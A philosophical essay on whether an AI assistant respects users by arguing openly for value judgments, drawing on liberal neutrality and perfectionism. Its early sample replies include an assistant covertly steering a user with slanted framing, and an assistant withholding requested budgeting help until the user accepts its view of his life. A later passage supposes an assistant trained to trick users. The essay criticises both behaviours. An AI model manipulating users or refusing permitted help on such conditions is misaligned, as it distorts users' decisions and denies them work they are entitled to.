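# Respecting users by giving reasons: whether an AI assistant may openly argue for value judgments

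## Two views of what respect requires

Liberal political philosophers disagree about how to respect people whose values differ from one's own. One tradition holds that respect requires neutrality, so those with power over others should not take sides on how those people ought to live. A rival tradition, which draws on Joseph Raz, Joseph Chan, Steven Wall and William Galston, holds that respect for rational agents rules out coercing or manipulating them but permits open argument about what is good. These philosophers had governments in mind, but the dispute now also applies to AI assistants, because people ask them how to live. The companies that build the assistants have to decide whether they should offer value judgments, and have published rules on the question.

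### Four answers to one question

A 38-year-old man inherits enough money to stop working. He asks an assistant whether spending his days on video games and streaming shows would be a good life. The assistant could answer in at least four ways.

It could give a neutral reply, which sets out considerations or positions and gives no verdict on which is better:

> Some people would say that you no longer have to work, and that enjoying your days is a perfectly good use of that freedom. Others would say that a life needs close relationships or something you're getting better at, and would worry that games and shows leave little room for either. It might help to think about what you'd miss from your job and who you'd see in an ordinary week.

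It could give a reasoned judgment, which states a value judgment as such, gives the reasons for it and leaves the decision to the user:

> I think it would probably be a poorer life than others you can now afford. There's nothing wrong with games, and a few months of them after years of work sounds great. But most people's lives go better with close relationships, and with something they're getting better at or that others depend on. Days spent like this tend to leave little room for either. I'd worry much less if you play with friends you care about. You know your life and I don't, so it's up to you how much weight to give this.

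It could resort to covert steering, an answer that looks neutral while its selection and framing push the user towards one choice:

> You can use this freedom in lots of ways! Some people spend it on games, although many of them end up feeling isolated. Others retrain, mentor teenagers or help run a local charity, and often describe these as the best years of their lives. Would you like a list of charities near you?

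Or it could offer conditional help, which makes assistance depend on the user's accepting a value judgment:

> I can draw up a budget that makes the inheritance last. But first I'd need you to agree that gaming all day is a waste of a life and to pick a more worthwhile goal for us to plan around.

Choosing between the neutral reply and the reasoned judgment requires an argument. Both are transparent and leave the choice to the man. Their main considerations, close relationships and getting better at something, are also the same. The reasoned judgment adds a conclusion and the claim that these considerations support it. The disagreement is over whether including that conclusion or leaving it out disrespects him.

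Anyone who defends giving reasoned judgments has to rule out covert steering and conditional help. Manipulation is influence that distorts how a person reaches decisions instead of engaging their judgment, and covert steering is a mild case of it. Every sentence in the answer might be true, but the man can't allow for a slant he doesn't know is there. Coercion is getting someone to act by threats or force that remove or worsen their options. Making help conditional by withholding a budget until he recants is much milder than imprisonment, but it still penalizes him for disagreeing. Defenders of the neutral reply also have to guard against covert steering, because a list of considerations is easy to slant.

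### The terms

"Respect" can mean admiration, which nobody owes to everyone. In 1977 Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect, which is thinking well of someone's character or conduct, from recognition respect, which is giving some fact about a person (that she is a judge, say, or simply that she is a person) its proper weight in deciding how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) classes respect for persons as a form of recognition respect that people owe to everyone, regardless of achievement or moral record. At least by this definition, someone can respect a person and still have a low opinion of that person's plan.

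Most modern accounts start from Kant, who held that persons are ends in themselves because they have rational and autonomous wills, and that no one may use them merely as means. On these accounts, respect for persons means treating people as they are owed as rational agents, who can think and act on reasons. Philosophers dispute what this requires. Some read it as a set of prohibitions, such as not interfering with people's efforts to make their own decisions. Others add positive duties, such as trying to see the world from the other person's point of view, or protecting people from choices that would harm them. Some also think that judging a person's conduct harshly can show more respect than treating him as not responsible for it. That view usually concerns blame for wrongdoing, and the man has done nothing wrong, so it supports the reasoned judgment less than it may seem to.

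A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worthwhile. *Conception of the good* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) quotes the liberal philosopher John Rawls's definition of it as "an ordered family of final ends and aims", where final ends are the things a person wants for their own sake. Few people could write down their own conception. The man's question suggests that he is still working his out, or has started to revise it now that a job no longer fills his week.

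Neutrality means not promoting, or not relying on, any disputed conception of the good. Perfectionism is the view that one may promote good ways of living, even where people disagree about them. Wall, himself a perfectionist, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) that perfectionists share the belief that some activities, relationships and states of affairs are good in themselves, whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. Perfectionists need not believe in one best life, though the name may suggest it. If friendship and understanding are both good and reason cannot rank them, then lives that mix the two in different proportions may all be worth living, with none of them best.

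So a perfectionist can tell the man that his plan is a poor one without having a particular replacement to recommend. The reasoned judgment above does roughly this, and it resembles what Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, calls a judgment on an impoverished way of life. Someone making such a judgment criticizes a life for lacking goods such as human relationships but does not rank the lives that contain them.

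### What neutrality asks of a state

Wall lists three common formulations of state neutrality:

- Consent: the state should not promote the good, by coercion or by gentler means, unless the people subject to its authority consent to its doing so.
- Consensus: the state should not aim to promote the good unless there is a consensus in society in favour of its doing so.
- Justification: the state should not justify what it does by appealing to conceptions of the good about which reasonable people disagree.

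These formulations give different results when applied to an assistant. The consent formulation seems to allow the reasoned judgment, because the man asked whether the life would be good, which looks a lot like consent to hear an answer. Under the consensus formulation, the result depends largely on how the judgment is worded. Nearly everyone agrees that friendship is good, but probably far fewer would agree that a life of gaming is a poor one. Only the justification formulation plainly excludes the reasoned judgment, because that judgment relies on a view of the good that a reasonable person could reject.

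Many neutralists also came to prefer the justification formulation, for reasons that Wall sets out. A state that promoted a religion with a firm consensus behind it could satisfy the consensus formulation and still not look neutral. Officials' aims are also hard to see, whereas the justifications they give are public. But Alan Patten and Matthew Kramer have pointed out a gap in the justification formulation. A state could justify promoting a religion on the ground that doing so keeps the peace, which is a neutral goal, but the policy would still favour one faith. Neutralists can close the gap with a fourth formulation, which adds that the state must not pursue neutral ends by promoting some permissible conceptions of the good over others. An assistant that nudged the man towards charity work for the sake of his blood pressure would violate this added condition.

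Neutralists generally allow policies that affect some ways of life more than others, as Wall explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. They also allow a state to favour just conceptions of the good over unjust ones. So if the man had asked whether to spend his days defrauding pensioners, a neutral assistant could have told him not to.

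### Larmore's argument from respect

Charles Larmore, who developed political liberalism alongside Rawls, defends neutrality without claiming that nobody knows how people should live. Young (2002), in *Illusions of Difference?*, explains that he avoids this claim because reasonable people also disagree about scepticism about the good, so it cannot serve as neutral ground. Larmore's case for neutrality is meant to hold even when one side has good grounds for thinking itself right, so it would apply even to a well-informed assistant.

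Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, rests the case on respect for persons. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Persons are beings who can think and act on the basis of reasons.
2. To respect a person as an end is to engage that capacity directly.
3. Anyone who imposes principles on other people must therefore be able to justify those principles to them as well as to himself.
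4. Reasonable people disagree about the good life, so a justification that relies on a disputed view of it will fail for some of them. Political principles must set such views aside.

Step 2 needs some care because threats also appeal to reason in a way. A person who obeys out of fear recognizes a good reason to be afraid. Larmore grants this but replies that someone who makes a threat uses the other person's rationality only to get compliance. He lets the acceptability of the rule depend on his own reason but not on the other person's.

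Step 4 includes Larmore's claim that reasonable people do not converge on questions about the fulfilled life. By reasonable people he means those who discuss a question honestly and try to apply the same powers of reasoning that they would use on any other subject. He thinks that the more they discuss these questions, the more they disagree, a lesson he traces to the century of religious wars in early modern Europe. Step 4 also needs a rule for handling disagreement, which Young finds in Larmore's norm of rational dialogue: when people disagree, they should retreat to beliefs they still share, and either settle the dispute from there or find a solution that goes around it. The norm covers how to continue a discussion but does not by itself forbid anyone to give up talking and use force, which in Larmore's scheme is forbidden by respect.

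Much depends on what "justify to" means. Larmore asks what citizens would accept if they were reasonable and committed to equal respect for one another, whether or not they actually agree. This could mean that a justification must start from what a person already believes, or only that it must offer him valid reasons he is capable of coming to see. Larmore needs something close to the first reading to get from step 3 to step 4. Galston and Wall think we respect people by giving them valid reasons. Larmore concedes in a footnote that Galston's sense of "respect" is genuine, but denies that it is the one that belongs at the foundation of liberal politics.

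Step 3 of the argument introduces force. Larmore divides moral principles into those that people can rightly be forced to follow and those whose violation warrants at most disapproval, and he counts only the enforceable ones as political. Because the state will back these principles with force, they need a justification that everyone subject to them could reasonably accept. He applies this requirement chiefly to constitutional principles and allows that ordinary majority decisions may sometimes appeal to controversial ideals of the good.

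Gerald Gaus, whose argument Mang reconstructs, also starts from coercion but extends neutrality much further. He holds that all political power is coercive and that a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Anti-smoking policies fail this test because people who all value health still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. Gentler measures fail too, since taxes pay for them and the state collects taxes by force. Gaus's reasoning would presumably rule out a public campaign urging the man to find something better to do, but it does not obviously rule out a friend saying the same thing.

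These arguments all concern states, which coerce, whereas an assistant mostly talks. The man can ask it for the opposite case, ignore what it tells him or close the window without penalty. Larmore himself ties this kind of respect to politics, which he describes as "relationships where the possibility of coercion is involved" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*). In *Respect for Persons* (2005), he adds that the convictions he would keep out of political principles are vital in other areas of life. There are exceptions, since an assistant can withhold help, as in the conditional answer, and a government could run one with tax money. Some neutralists also object to something other than force. Martha Nussbaum objects that a state that publicly denigrates people's doctrines marks those people as less worthy than other citizens, which words alone can do.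 But in the ordinary case, steps 1 and 2 apply fully to the man's conversation, while step 3 does not apply because no principle is being imposed on him. The question is therefore what respect requires of speech alone.

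## Giving reasons as a form of respect

Perfectionists answer that one way to respect people is to offer them reasons, including reasons to change their minds about how to live. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People owe one another respect as rational agents, who can think and act on reasons.
2. Rational agents can revise their views, including their views about what makes a life worthwhile.
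3. Offering someone valid reasons engages that power.
4. So openly arguing against a person's values is compatible with respecting that person.

Larmore and other neutralists also accept the first premise. Joseph Raz supplied the second and William Galston the third, and Steven Wall combined them into a rival to the neutralist account of respect. None of the four steps depends on a government's powers.

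### The premises

Harris, in *Reconstructing Galston's conception of state neutrality*, sets out the Kantian version of the first premise. On this view, persons have dignity because, unlike other animals, they can set ends that reflect their own idea of a good life and take responsibility for their own happiness. Nobody may trade that dignity for anything else, even great happiness. So if the assistant tricked the man into a more sociable life, it couldn't justify the trick by how much happier he became. But the premise only requires others to respect his power to decide how to live, and arguing with him leaves that power intact.

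The second premise comes from Raz's 1998 essay "Disagreement in Politics". Wall uses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to question a step neutralists often take, from respecting a person to respecting her current views. People can revise their views in response to evidence, argument and reflection. Wall says it is unclear why a state that respects this ability must also respect mistaken views. The premise is only that people have the ability, not that they change their minds easily or that arguments are usually the cause. The man seems to be using this ability. He presumably had a view of a good life that included a job, and the inheritance has made him reconsider it.

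Galston supports the third premise in *Liberal Purposes* (1991), where he argues that people show others respect by offering them their true reasons. Wall cites him for the claim that a state can favour a sound ideal of the good and still respect the citizens who reject it, if officials give the reasons that make the ideal sound. By giving these reasons, officials try to engage the citizens' rational powers.

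Galston asks for true reasons, the ones that actually move the speaker, while Wall asks for valid ones, which support the conclusion. A reason can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the man's sister warns him that gaming will leave him lonely, but she is warning him because she wants him free to look after her children. Her warning may be valid, but it isn't her true reason. A friend who warns him because he believes screens drain a person's life force gives a true reason, but not a valid one. The man can examine both reasons and reject the friend's, but he can't allow for his sister's motive because he doesn't know it. Sincerity therefore seems to matter more to respect, and validity more to the quality of the advice. An assistant can't promise that its reasons are valid, since it may be wrong about what makes lives go well, but it can say how sure it is. Whether the reasons it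 states are its true ones is a separate problem.

The conclusion is only that arguing for a verdict is compatible with respect. It doesn't imply that respect requires anyone to volunteer a verdict, or that the neutral reply fails to respect the man. It also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else about the exchange is disrespectful. Even a good argument can be disrespectful if someone makes it with a sneer or at a funeral. A critic can therefore accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that respect requires something more. Martha Nussbaum does this, while Gerald Gaus attacks the third premise.

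In the inheritance example, the reasoned judgment gives the man several claims to test. He might reply that he plays every evening with four friends from school. This would undercut the claim that gaming leaves little room for close relationships and, according to the judgment itself, would count in his favour. Or he might accept the factual claims and still think he has earned his rest. In either case, he is doing what he can do according to the first two premises.

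At least one neutralist agrees that someone can argue for a value judgment without being disrespectful. Schefczyk (2012), in *Neutralism, Perfectionism and Respect for Persons*, bases neutrality on what he calls first-person authority, a person's right to decide which of his own decent reasons to act on. He borrows the case of a man who must choose between marriage and a career. The man knows that his talents are modest and his prospects poor, so he has more reason to marry, but he also has decent reasons to stick with the career. Nobody may force or trick him into marrying, even if they know he would be better off. But Schefczyk doesn't think it disrespectful in itself for a friend to tell him why she believes marriage would give him a better life.

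He adds that the man may decide whether to hear this advice and when he has heard enough. A friend can press harder than a stranger, but even a friend has to stop when told to. The man with the inheritance asked for an opinion, so giving him a reasoned judgment meets this condition. If he had asked only for a budget, he wouldn't have invited that judgment. If he says after the first answer that he would rather talk about money, an assistant that returned to his friendships would be ignoring his authority over the conversation, however good its reasons.

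### Respect for capacities and respect for convictions

Wall sorts the dispute into two accounts of what respect for rational agents requires of a state. Respect (1) amounts to respect for their capacities, and Respect (2) to respect for their convictions.

- Respect for capacities requires the state to respect people's rational powers, including their power to examine and revise their conceptions of the good. When the state supports a sound conception, it must also give citizens valid reasons for doing so.
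- Respect for convictions requires the state to respect the doctrines that people hold, whether sound or not, on two conditions. People must have reached them by an appropriately reasonable use of their rational powers, and the doctrines must be part of their sense of who they are.

The argument for giving reasons relies on respect for capacities. On that account, whether the reasoned judgment respected the man depends mainly on whether it gave him something to assess and left him free to reject it. Respect for convictions also takes into account what he believes and how much it means to him. That probably makes no difference in his case, because he has floated a plan and asked what the assistant thinks of it, so the plan is hardly part of his identity yet.

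Suppose instead that, after twenty years of prayer and thought, he plans to use the money to pay off his debts and enter a silent monastery, and he asks the assistant whether that would be a good life. Respect for capacities still permits the assistant to say no and give reasons. Respect for convictions may not permit this, because his faith is central to who he is and he has thought about it carefully.

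In the encyclopedia, Wall doesn't choose between the two accounts. He concludes only that appealing to respect alone can't establish state neutrality, because philosophers disagree about what respect involves. Likewise, someone who defends reasoned judgments as a way of respecting people as rational agents has so far only said which account she prefers. McWatters (2010), in *Religious Conviction, Respect, and the Doctrine of Restraint in the Exclusionist-Inclusionist Debate*, reaches a similar view about religious arguments in politics. He holds that we must work out a conception of respect before we can settle what it requires of citizens, and that any such conception will rest on a wider ethical theory.

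Wall (2014) does take a side in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, arguing against Nussbaum that perfectionists can give an appealing account of respect for persons. His argument depends on whether respect has to take account of how well people reason, which is also the main issue in Nussbaum's objection.

### When no shared reason turns up

Premise 3 is easiest to accept when the speaker can start from something the hearer already believes. If the man says he dreads being lonely, the assistant can argue from there. But if he shares none of its starting points, it has to choose between giving its own reasons anyway and keeping quiet.

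Writing about religious citizens who support coercive laws, Christopher Eberle separates two duties that bear on this choice. Gaus quotes both principles in *Religious Convictions in Liberal Politics*, a review of Eberle's 2002 book. Under the principle of pursuit, a citizen must look for a public justification for the laws she favours, meaning roughly one that connects with other people's points of view. Under the principle of restraint, she must not support a coercive law if she has no such justification. Eberle accepts pursuit and rejects restraint, so a citizen who has honestly looked for a public justification and failed to find one has done her duty.

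Eberle expects considerable effort from the citizen. She has to find a justification that she herself judges sound, and refuse to back the law if she can't. She has to tell others her reasons and try to connect them with what they already believe and value. She also has to listen to their criticisms to learn from them, and refuse to support any law that would violate their integrity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* illustrates restraint with a citizen called Rick, who votes to criminalize homosexual relations. The only argument he finds persuasive appeals to a natural order established by God, and he believes many of the people the law would coerce have no good reason, from their own perspective, to accept it. Defenders of restraint object to his support for the law, but not to religious argument as such. In the version the encyclopedia sets out,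 citizens may argue publicly for a law on religious grounds as long as they also have a plausible secular case and are prepared to offer it.

Gaus thinks that Eberle asks too little of citizens, and quotes Yoda: "Do or do not. There is no try." He argues that if a citizen imposes her point on someone who has no good justification for accepting it, she is in the end subjecting him to her power, however conscientious she has been. *In Defense of Restraint* (2012) also argues against Eberle, and treats restraint as a necessary consequence of democratic respect. It tests the idea partly on an imaginary case of "sacred dandelions" and laws against lawn maintenance.

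Someone who doesn't believe dandelions are sacred would understandably object to such a law, but would have much less to complain about if a neighbour merely explained why she never mows. Both replies to Eberle depend on coercion, so they give an assistant little reason to keep quiet when it can't find common ground with a user. Gaus points out that Eberle's argument closely resembles that of perfectionists such as Wall. He criticises both because he thinks they would let people force others to live by supposed truths that those others have no good reason to accept. This criticism has much less force against what someone says in a conversation.

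Most of Eberle's conditions also apply to the man's conversation. The assistant shouldn't state a verdict that it can't support. It should look for a version of its reasons that starts from something the man cares about, and it should take his objections seriously. If they still disagree, it can say that it still thinks the plan is poor, explain why, and then help with the budget.

### What a committee owes the members it outvotes

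Natalie Stoljar argues that respect depends on how people deal with one another, not on whether the outcome favours anyone's view. In her example, a workplace committee has to respect all its members, including those who disagree with its final decision, but it doesn't have to stay neutral between their views. It respects them by treating them as people with a point of view, which means letting them give their reasons and answer opposing arguments.

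She makes the same point about courts, drawing on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A judge can't rule for both sides, but can still respect the losing party by letting it see the evidence and present its case, and by giving a decision that responds to its submissions. Stoljar also cites Denise Meyerson, who draws on social psychology to argue that people care about whether the decision-maker is polite and trustworthy as well as about winning, and that they tend to see a chance to present their side as a sign that others value them as members of the group.

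On Stoljar's account, a single answer can't settle whether an assistant respected the man, because much depends on how it responds when he replies. Suppose he writes that he spent his thirties caring for his father and wants a few years with no duties. If the assistant considers this and says whether it changes its answer, it treats him as Stoljar's committee treats its members. If it only repeats its first answer in slightly warmer words, it doesn't treat him that way, even though that answer gave good reasons.

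The analogy has a weak point, because committees and courts have to decide something, while an assistant could leave the man's question open. A neutralist might say that this option makes taking sides harder to excuse. But Stoljar's examples don't work by excusing disrespect. Hardly anyone thinks that outvoted committee members have been wronged, even unavoidably, so reaching a conclusion against someone's view is not disrespectful in itself. The argument for giving reasons requires only that. The man is also better placed than a committee member, who is bound by the vote, because he can reject the assistant's conclusion.

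### Convictions close to a person's identity

Nussbaum agrees with Wall and Stoljar that respect is for persons and not directly for their doctrines. But in her view doctrines are "so deeply a part of people's search for the meaning of life" that the two are hard to separate in practice. So she thinks a state lowers people's standing when it publicly denigrates their doctrines. Giving reasons doesn't obviously prevent this. A ministry could publish a careful argument that a minority faith is foolish, and its members might still feel that the ministry had lowered their standing.

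Wall first replies that the objection's appeal to identity protects only convictions that are central to a person's identity, not peripheral ones. The line between the two is blurred and varies from person to person. The appeal may protect the would-be monk's faith, but probably not the other man's half-formed plan to play games.

The objection also has to say how reasonable a conviction must be to earn protection. Not even Nussbaum protects every conviction that people hold dear. Wall compares three possible standards:

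| Standard | A conception of the good qualifies if | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully reasonable | The people who hold it would keep it as they learned more and reflected critically, and they fit their beliefs to the evidence and watch for more | Relatively few of the conceptions that people now hold |
| Moderately reasonable | They would keep it given the evidence they have, they are minimally consistent, and they update when they become aware of new evidence | More, but not conceptions built around astrology, for instance |
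| Minimally reasonable | It comes from a person's efforts to find meaning or value in life | Nearly all, including irrational and even silly ones |

Wall argues that none of these standards gives neutralists what they want. The two stricter ones fit the idea that people deserve respect because they can respond to reasons, but they leave many convictions unprotected, so the state could favour some disputed ways of life over less reasonable ones. The minimal standard protects enough convictions to support broad neutrality, but it does so by ignoring how well people have used their reason, so it fits poorly with the idea that reason earns them respect.

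This is a strong reply to Larmore, who grounds respect in people's capacity to think and act on reasons. It is weaker against Nussbaum, who could say that people deserve respect because they are searching for meaning, however badly they reason. She has noticed the problem that Wall raises. As Wall explains, she points out that political liberals use "reasonable" in two senses, one purely ethical and one that also covers how well a person reasons. She argues that liberals who adopt the second sense can no longer sharply distinguish their account of respect from a perfectionist one. Wall adopts the second sense anyway, and thinks that this difficulty makes perfectionism more plausible.

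Wall probably has the stronger argument. Respect for people's capacities also supports the most appealing part of Nussbaum's position, that a person who plans her life by astrology surely deserves respect. She can weigh evidence, even if she isn't doing it well here, and a friend who shows her why horoscopes don't predict anything is appealing to that ability. Nussbaum needs the stronger claim that the friend should leave her belief alone, which is much less obvious.

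Stoljar adds the counterexample of a white supremacist whose racism may be as central to his identity as anyone's religion. Nussbaum lets the state oppose unreasonable doctrines like his. If opposing a conviction so central to someone's identity disrespects him, she has to accept that the state may disrespect racists as persons. Stoljar thinks it better to say that even racists are owed respect, and that others can show it by hearing them out and answering them while still opposing their beliefs.

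Nussbaum is also worried specifically about a government that publicly denigrates what people believe, not about disagreement in general. An assistant that talks to a user in private doesn't lower his standing in front of anyone else, though the difference from a government is smaller if the assistant gives the same verdict to everyone who asks about monastic life. It can still denigrate him in private, for example by telling the would-be monk that only a frightened person would shut himself away. It could instead give him a reason to reconsider without belittling him, by saying that it has doubts about the plan because he has described several friendships that clearly matter to him and the order's rules would end most of them. The closer a conviction is to someone's identity, the easier it is to belittle him by accident and the more it hurts. That is a reason for the assistant to argue more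 carefully, but Nussbaum's argument doesn't show that it must not argue at all.

### Talking to and talking at

Gaus objects that some reason-giving fails to engage the hearer at all. In *Talking To and Talking At*, part of a Cato Unbound exchange with Eric Mack and others, he distinguishes two senses of justification. In the first, which he calls talking to someone, a person justifies a claim to someone who disagrees by showing her reasons she can grasp, either readily or with as much thought as others can reasonably expect of her. In the second, a person concludes from his own values that he may go ahead, and he may add that a reason really does apply to her, even though she could never come to see it. Gaus calls this talking at her. He thinks the added claim only obscures what is going on, and that it would be more honest for the speaker to admit he is acting as he sees fit.

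He illustrates the difference with two teachers of first-year economics. The first gives his advanced lectures on new developments in theory. The second starts from a few general principles and tries to show her students how they make sense. Some students in either class may never get the point, but the second teacher is still talking to her students because she has pitched the material at a level they could come to understand. If the first teacher insists that his students have reason to accept everything he says, because there are good reasons for it, he is covering up the fact that he is "talking to satisfy himself".

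We can imagine two different users in the inheritance example. The first has always valued his friends but hasn't noticed that he sees nearly all of them at work. When the assistant says that days of gaming leave little room for close relationships, he can follow the argument from things he already cares about. Gaus would count this as talking to him, even though he might still decide that the games are worth it. The assistant only has to give him a reason he can grasp. Gaus sets a stricter standard for laws, which must give every citizen a conclusive reason.

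The second user has lived alone contentedly for years. He thinks honestly about the answer for a week and still can't see why close relationships should count in favour of a life he wouldn't enjoy more than his present one. On Gaus's account, an assistant that still tells him relationships would be good for him is talking at him. Premise 3 would then fail in his case, because nothing the assistant said engaged his power to reason.

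Mack replies to Gaus in Cato Unbound's *Talking To, Talking At* (2011) with the example of Betty, who is about to do something nasty. In Gaus's sense, she has reason to stop only if good deliberation would lead her there from her existing goals, aspirations and commitments. Mack thinks there can also be a reason for her to stop that she doesn't yet care about. As he reads Gaus, nobody can give her a new reason, and others can only show her where something she already values leads. Mack disagrees because he thinks deliberation includes judging whether to take on a new consideration, so someone who presents her with one is addressing her. He also calls it unfair of Gaus to argue from considerations that people couldn't possibly grasp.

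Mack's reply shows that the solitary man may understand the point even though he fails to see it as a reason for him. He knows people say that friends notice when something is wrong and remember who you used to be, but nothing he cares about makes this matter to him. Mack seems right that an assistant can still address a man like this. People do come to value things they were once indifferent to, sometimes because a friend kept telling them to try. The assistant could suggest that he join a weekly gaming club for two months and see whether he looks forward to it. That would let him test the reason, and he could still decide afterwards that it was wrong.

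Or he may be unable to understand the point, however carefully anyone explains it. Here perfectionists should concede that Gaus is right. Wall himself assumes that people with mistaken views aren't "rationally sealed off" from true ones, and this man would be, at least on this subject. Offering him the reason wouldn't engage his judgment, but it wouldn't necessarily insult him either, since a polite sentence he can't use does little harm. It would become disrespectful if the assistant could tell he couldn't follow and kept insisting, or if it treated his confusion as stubbornness. Eberle makes a related concession about laws, saying that people with no accessible reason to accept a religious law don't deserve blame for failing to comply with it, and that religious citizens should pity them. Gaus replies that pitying fellow citizens has a moral drawback of its own.

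An assistant usually can't tell from a single message which of these people it is talking to. Gaus's test depends on what someone could grasp after as much thought as others can fairly expect of him, and the assistant doesn't know that in advance. Gaus excludes very few people entirely from the practice of giving reasons. He doesn't exclude anyone for silly mistakes, and he expressly includes Scientologists. An assistant that withholds an argument about friendship because it assumes the man couldn't follow it rates his abilities lower than one that offers the argument and waits for his answer.

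Gaus mainly worries about people who use a moral theory to claim authority over how others live and to hold them responsible for failing to submit. In the inheritance example, the assistant gives a reasoned judgment without claiming such authority. It says "I think" and leaves the man to weigh the reasons. It would come much closer to what Gaus describes if it told him that any rational person could see his plan was a mistake.

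The economics teachers also suggest what to do for the man who can't follow. The assistant could start with something simpler, such as asking who he would call if he fell ill, and see whether that means anything to him. If it doesn't, the assistant has no more reasons to offer him on this point and can help with whatever else he asked for.

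## Coercion and manipulation as the limits of permissible influence

An adviser who can't convince the man with the inheritance that friends matter may still be sure he is right, and may be tempted to frighten or trick the man into joining a club. The man might later be glad he joined, but Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) explains why the adviser would still have wronged him.

### Raz on independence

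Raz values personal autonomy, by which he means being part author of one's own life. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out the three conditions that Raz thinks a person needs for it:

- Mental abilities: enough rationality and self-awareness to make plans and carry them out.
- Adequate options: a varied range of choices, some about large matters such as friends and careers and some about small ones.
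- Independence: freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Raz gives two examples of people without adequate options. A man stuck in a pit can make only trivial choices, such as when to sleep. A woman hunted by a wild animal can think only about how to stay alive. A threat can have a similar effect. If a gangster threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless she obeys him, obeying is the only way she can keep the life she has, even if she could live well enough without the piano.

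Independence is separate from how many options a person has. Suppose a storm cuts off the man's internet for a month, so he spends his evenings in the pub, or his sister cuts the cable to get him there. He has the same options in both cases, but only his sister subjects his will to her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) makes a similar point with a willing slave, who does valuable work and would choose to do all of it without orders. He still isn't autonomous, because he lives under someone else's command.

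Coercion violates a person's independence by removing or worsening their options. Manipulation can leave every option in place but still distort how the person forms preferences or makes decisions.

Raz also argues that coercion and manipulation are disrespectful even when they do hardly any damage. In his view, they usually reduce people's options or distort their decisions, and because of this a social convention has developed under which they express disregard or even contempt for the person. There are exceptions, such as dragging someone out of the path of a car. But a small trick that got the man to a gaming club would express disregard for him even if he loved the club. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that this makes Raz's idea of autonomy deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated, since a person's autonomy depends partly on how other people treat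 him.

This argument doesn't depend much on whether software can express contempt, which someone might doubt because the convention developed among people. If a company trained its assistant to trick users for their own good, the company would have decided to treat them that way, and they could fairly resent the company for it. The fact that the convention is based on also holds for machines, because a slanted answer distorts the man's decision whether a person or a machine wrote it.

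### What Raz does not say

Raz thinks coercion is sometimes permissible. In his view, a state may pursue any sound moral goal, but there are limits on the means it may use. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. Raz's version also covers harm to the person himself, so it would let a state force people to do at least some things for their own protection. As Burra explains, Raz also thinks an ideal liberal state wouldn't insult its citizens by coercing them, provided its public morality was committed to protecting their autonomy.

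Raz's gentler alternatives to force are mostly subsidies, taxes and honours rather than argument. They include grants for community centres and a higher tax on hunting. If a council paid the man to join a choir, he would have a new reason to sing, but he would learn nothing about what singing adds to a life. So Raz mainly explains what an adviser must not do, and the case for arguing with people has to come from Galston and Wall.

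### George's objection

Raz wants the law to discourage victimless immorality gently but not to criminalize it. Robert George, a conservative legal philosopher and fellow perfectionist, doubts that Raz can justify even these limits on means. In *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, George (1991) argues that Raz's perfectionism gives no ground for rejecting such criminal laws in principle.

The difficulty comes from Raz's view that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. On that view, a state that closes off a worthless option seems to take away nothing of value. Wall makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that such a state may do "no perfectionist harm and much perfectionist good". If gaming all day were worthless, the man would apparently lose nothing of value if the state banned it.

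Raz replies that coercion does more harm than just removing the option it targets. It expresses domination and disrespect, and criminal penalties invade autonomy indiscriminately. If a court jailed the man for gaming, he would lose his family life, his chance of a job and his walks in the park, as well as his console.

This is convincing about prison, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many penalties are much milder. The footballer Jermaine Pennant started a top-division match for Birmingham while wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for drink-driving, and he plainly still had valuable options. A state could also replace its tobacco tax with a fine for smoking that cost smokers less than the tax did. To oppose such mild penalties, Raz has to rely on the insult, and he then needs to explain why the convention counts against a fine for harmless vice but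 not against a fine for theft.

His best answer probably starts from his remark about the ideal liberal state. A fine for theft protects the owner's control over her own life, and the thief has the same protection against others. A fine for gaming overrides the man's control over his own life without protecting anyone's. So coercion needn't insult the person coerced if it serves everyone's autonomy, but it does if it only corrects his taste.

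Perfectionists can strengthen this answer by dropping the claim that bad options contribute nothing to autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds that claim too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate range of options. For instance, someone who stays sober in a town without alcohol has had little chance to choose sobriety.

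But these replies give a state only strong reasons not to enforce morality, not an absolute bar. It could still claim that the moral gain outweighed the insult. So George seems right about what follows from Raz's premises. This matters less for an assistant, which has a much weaker excuse for coercion than a legislature does. The man could get his budget somewhere else, so withholding it would probably only insult him.

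### Waldron's objection to gentler measures

Jeremy Waldron objects to the subsidies and taxes themselves. A state that makes opera cheaper or gambling more expensive changes what people get from each choice. He argues that this can be manipulation, and that doing it on purpose is insulting because "it treats the agent as someone incapable of making independent moral decisions". Someone choosing between opera and football should compare the two, and a subsidy adds a consideration unrelated to their merits.

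Jonathan Quong, a political liberal, uses a version of this objection to accuse Raz of inconsistency. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong’s Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, explains that Quong borrows an account of manipulation from Robert Nozick. On this account, A manipulates B when:

1. A intentionally changes the situation in which B chooses.
2. A does this to get B to make a particular choice that B would not otherwise have made.
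3. B preferred the situation as it was.

Subsidies seem to violate independence because taxes pay for them. Suppose the state takes £20 from a man and cuts the price of a theatre ticket by £20. He breaks even if he goes to the theatre but is £20 poorer if he stays at home. He would rather have kept the money and spent it as he liked. Quong therefore thinks that if Raz opposes moral coercion because it violates independence, he should oppose these subsidies too.

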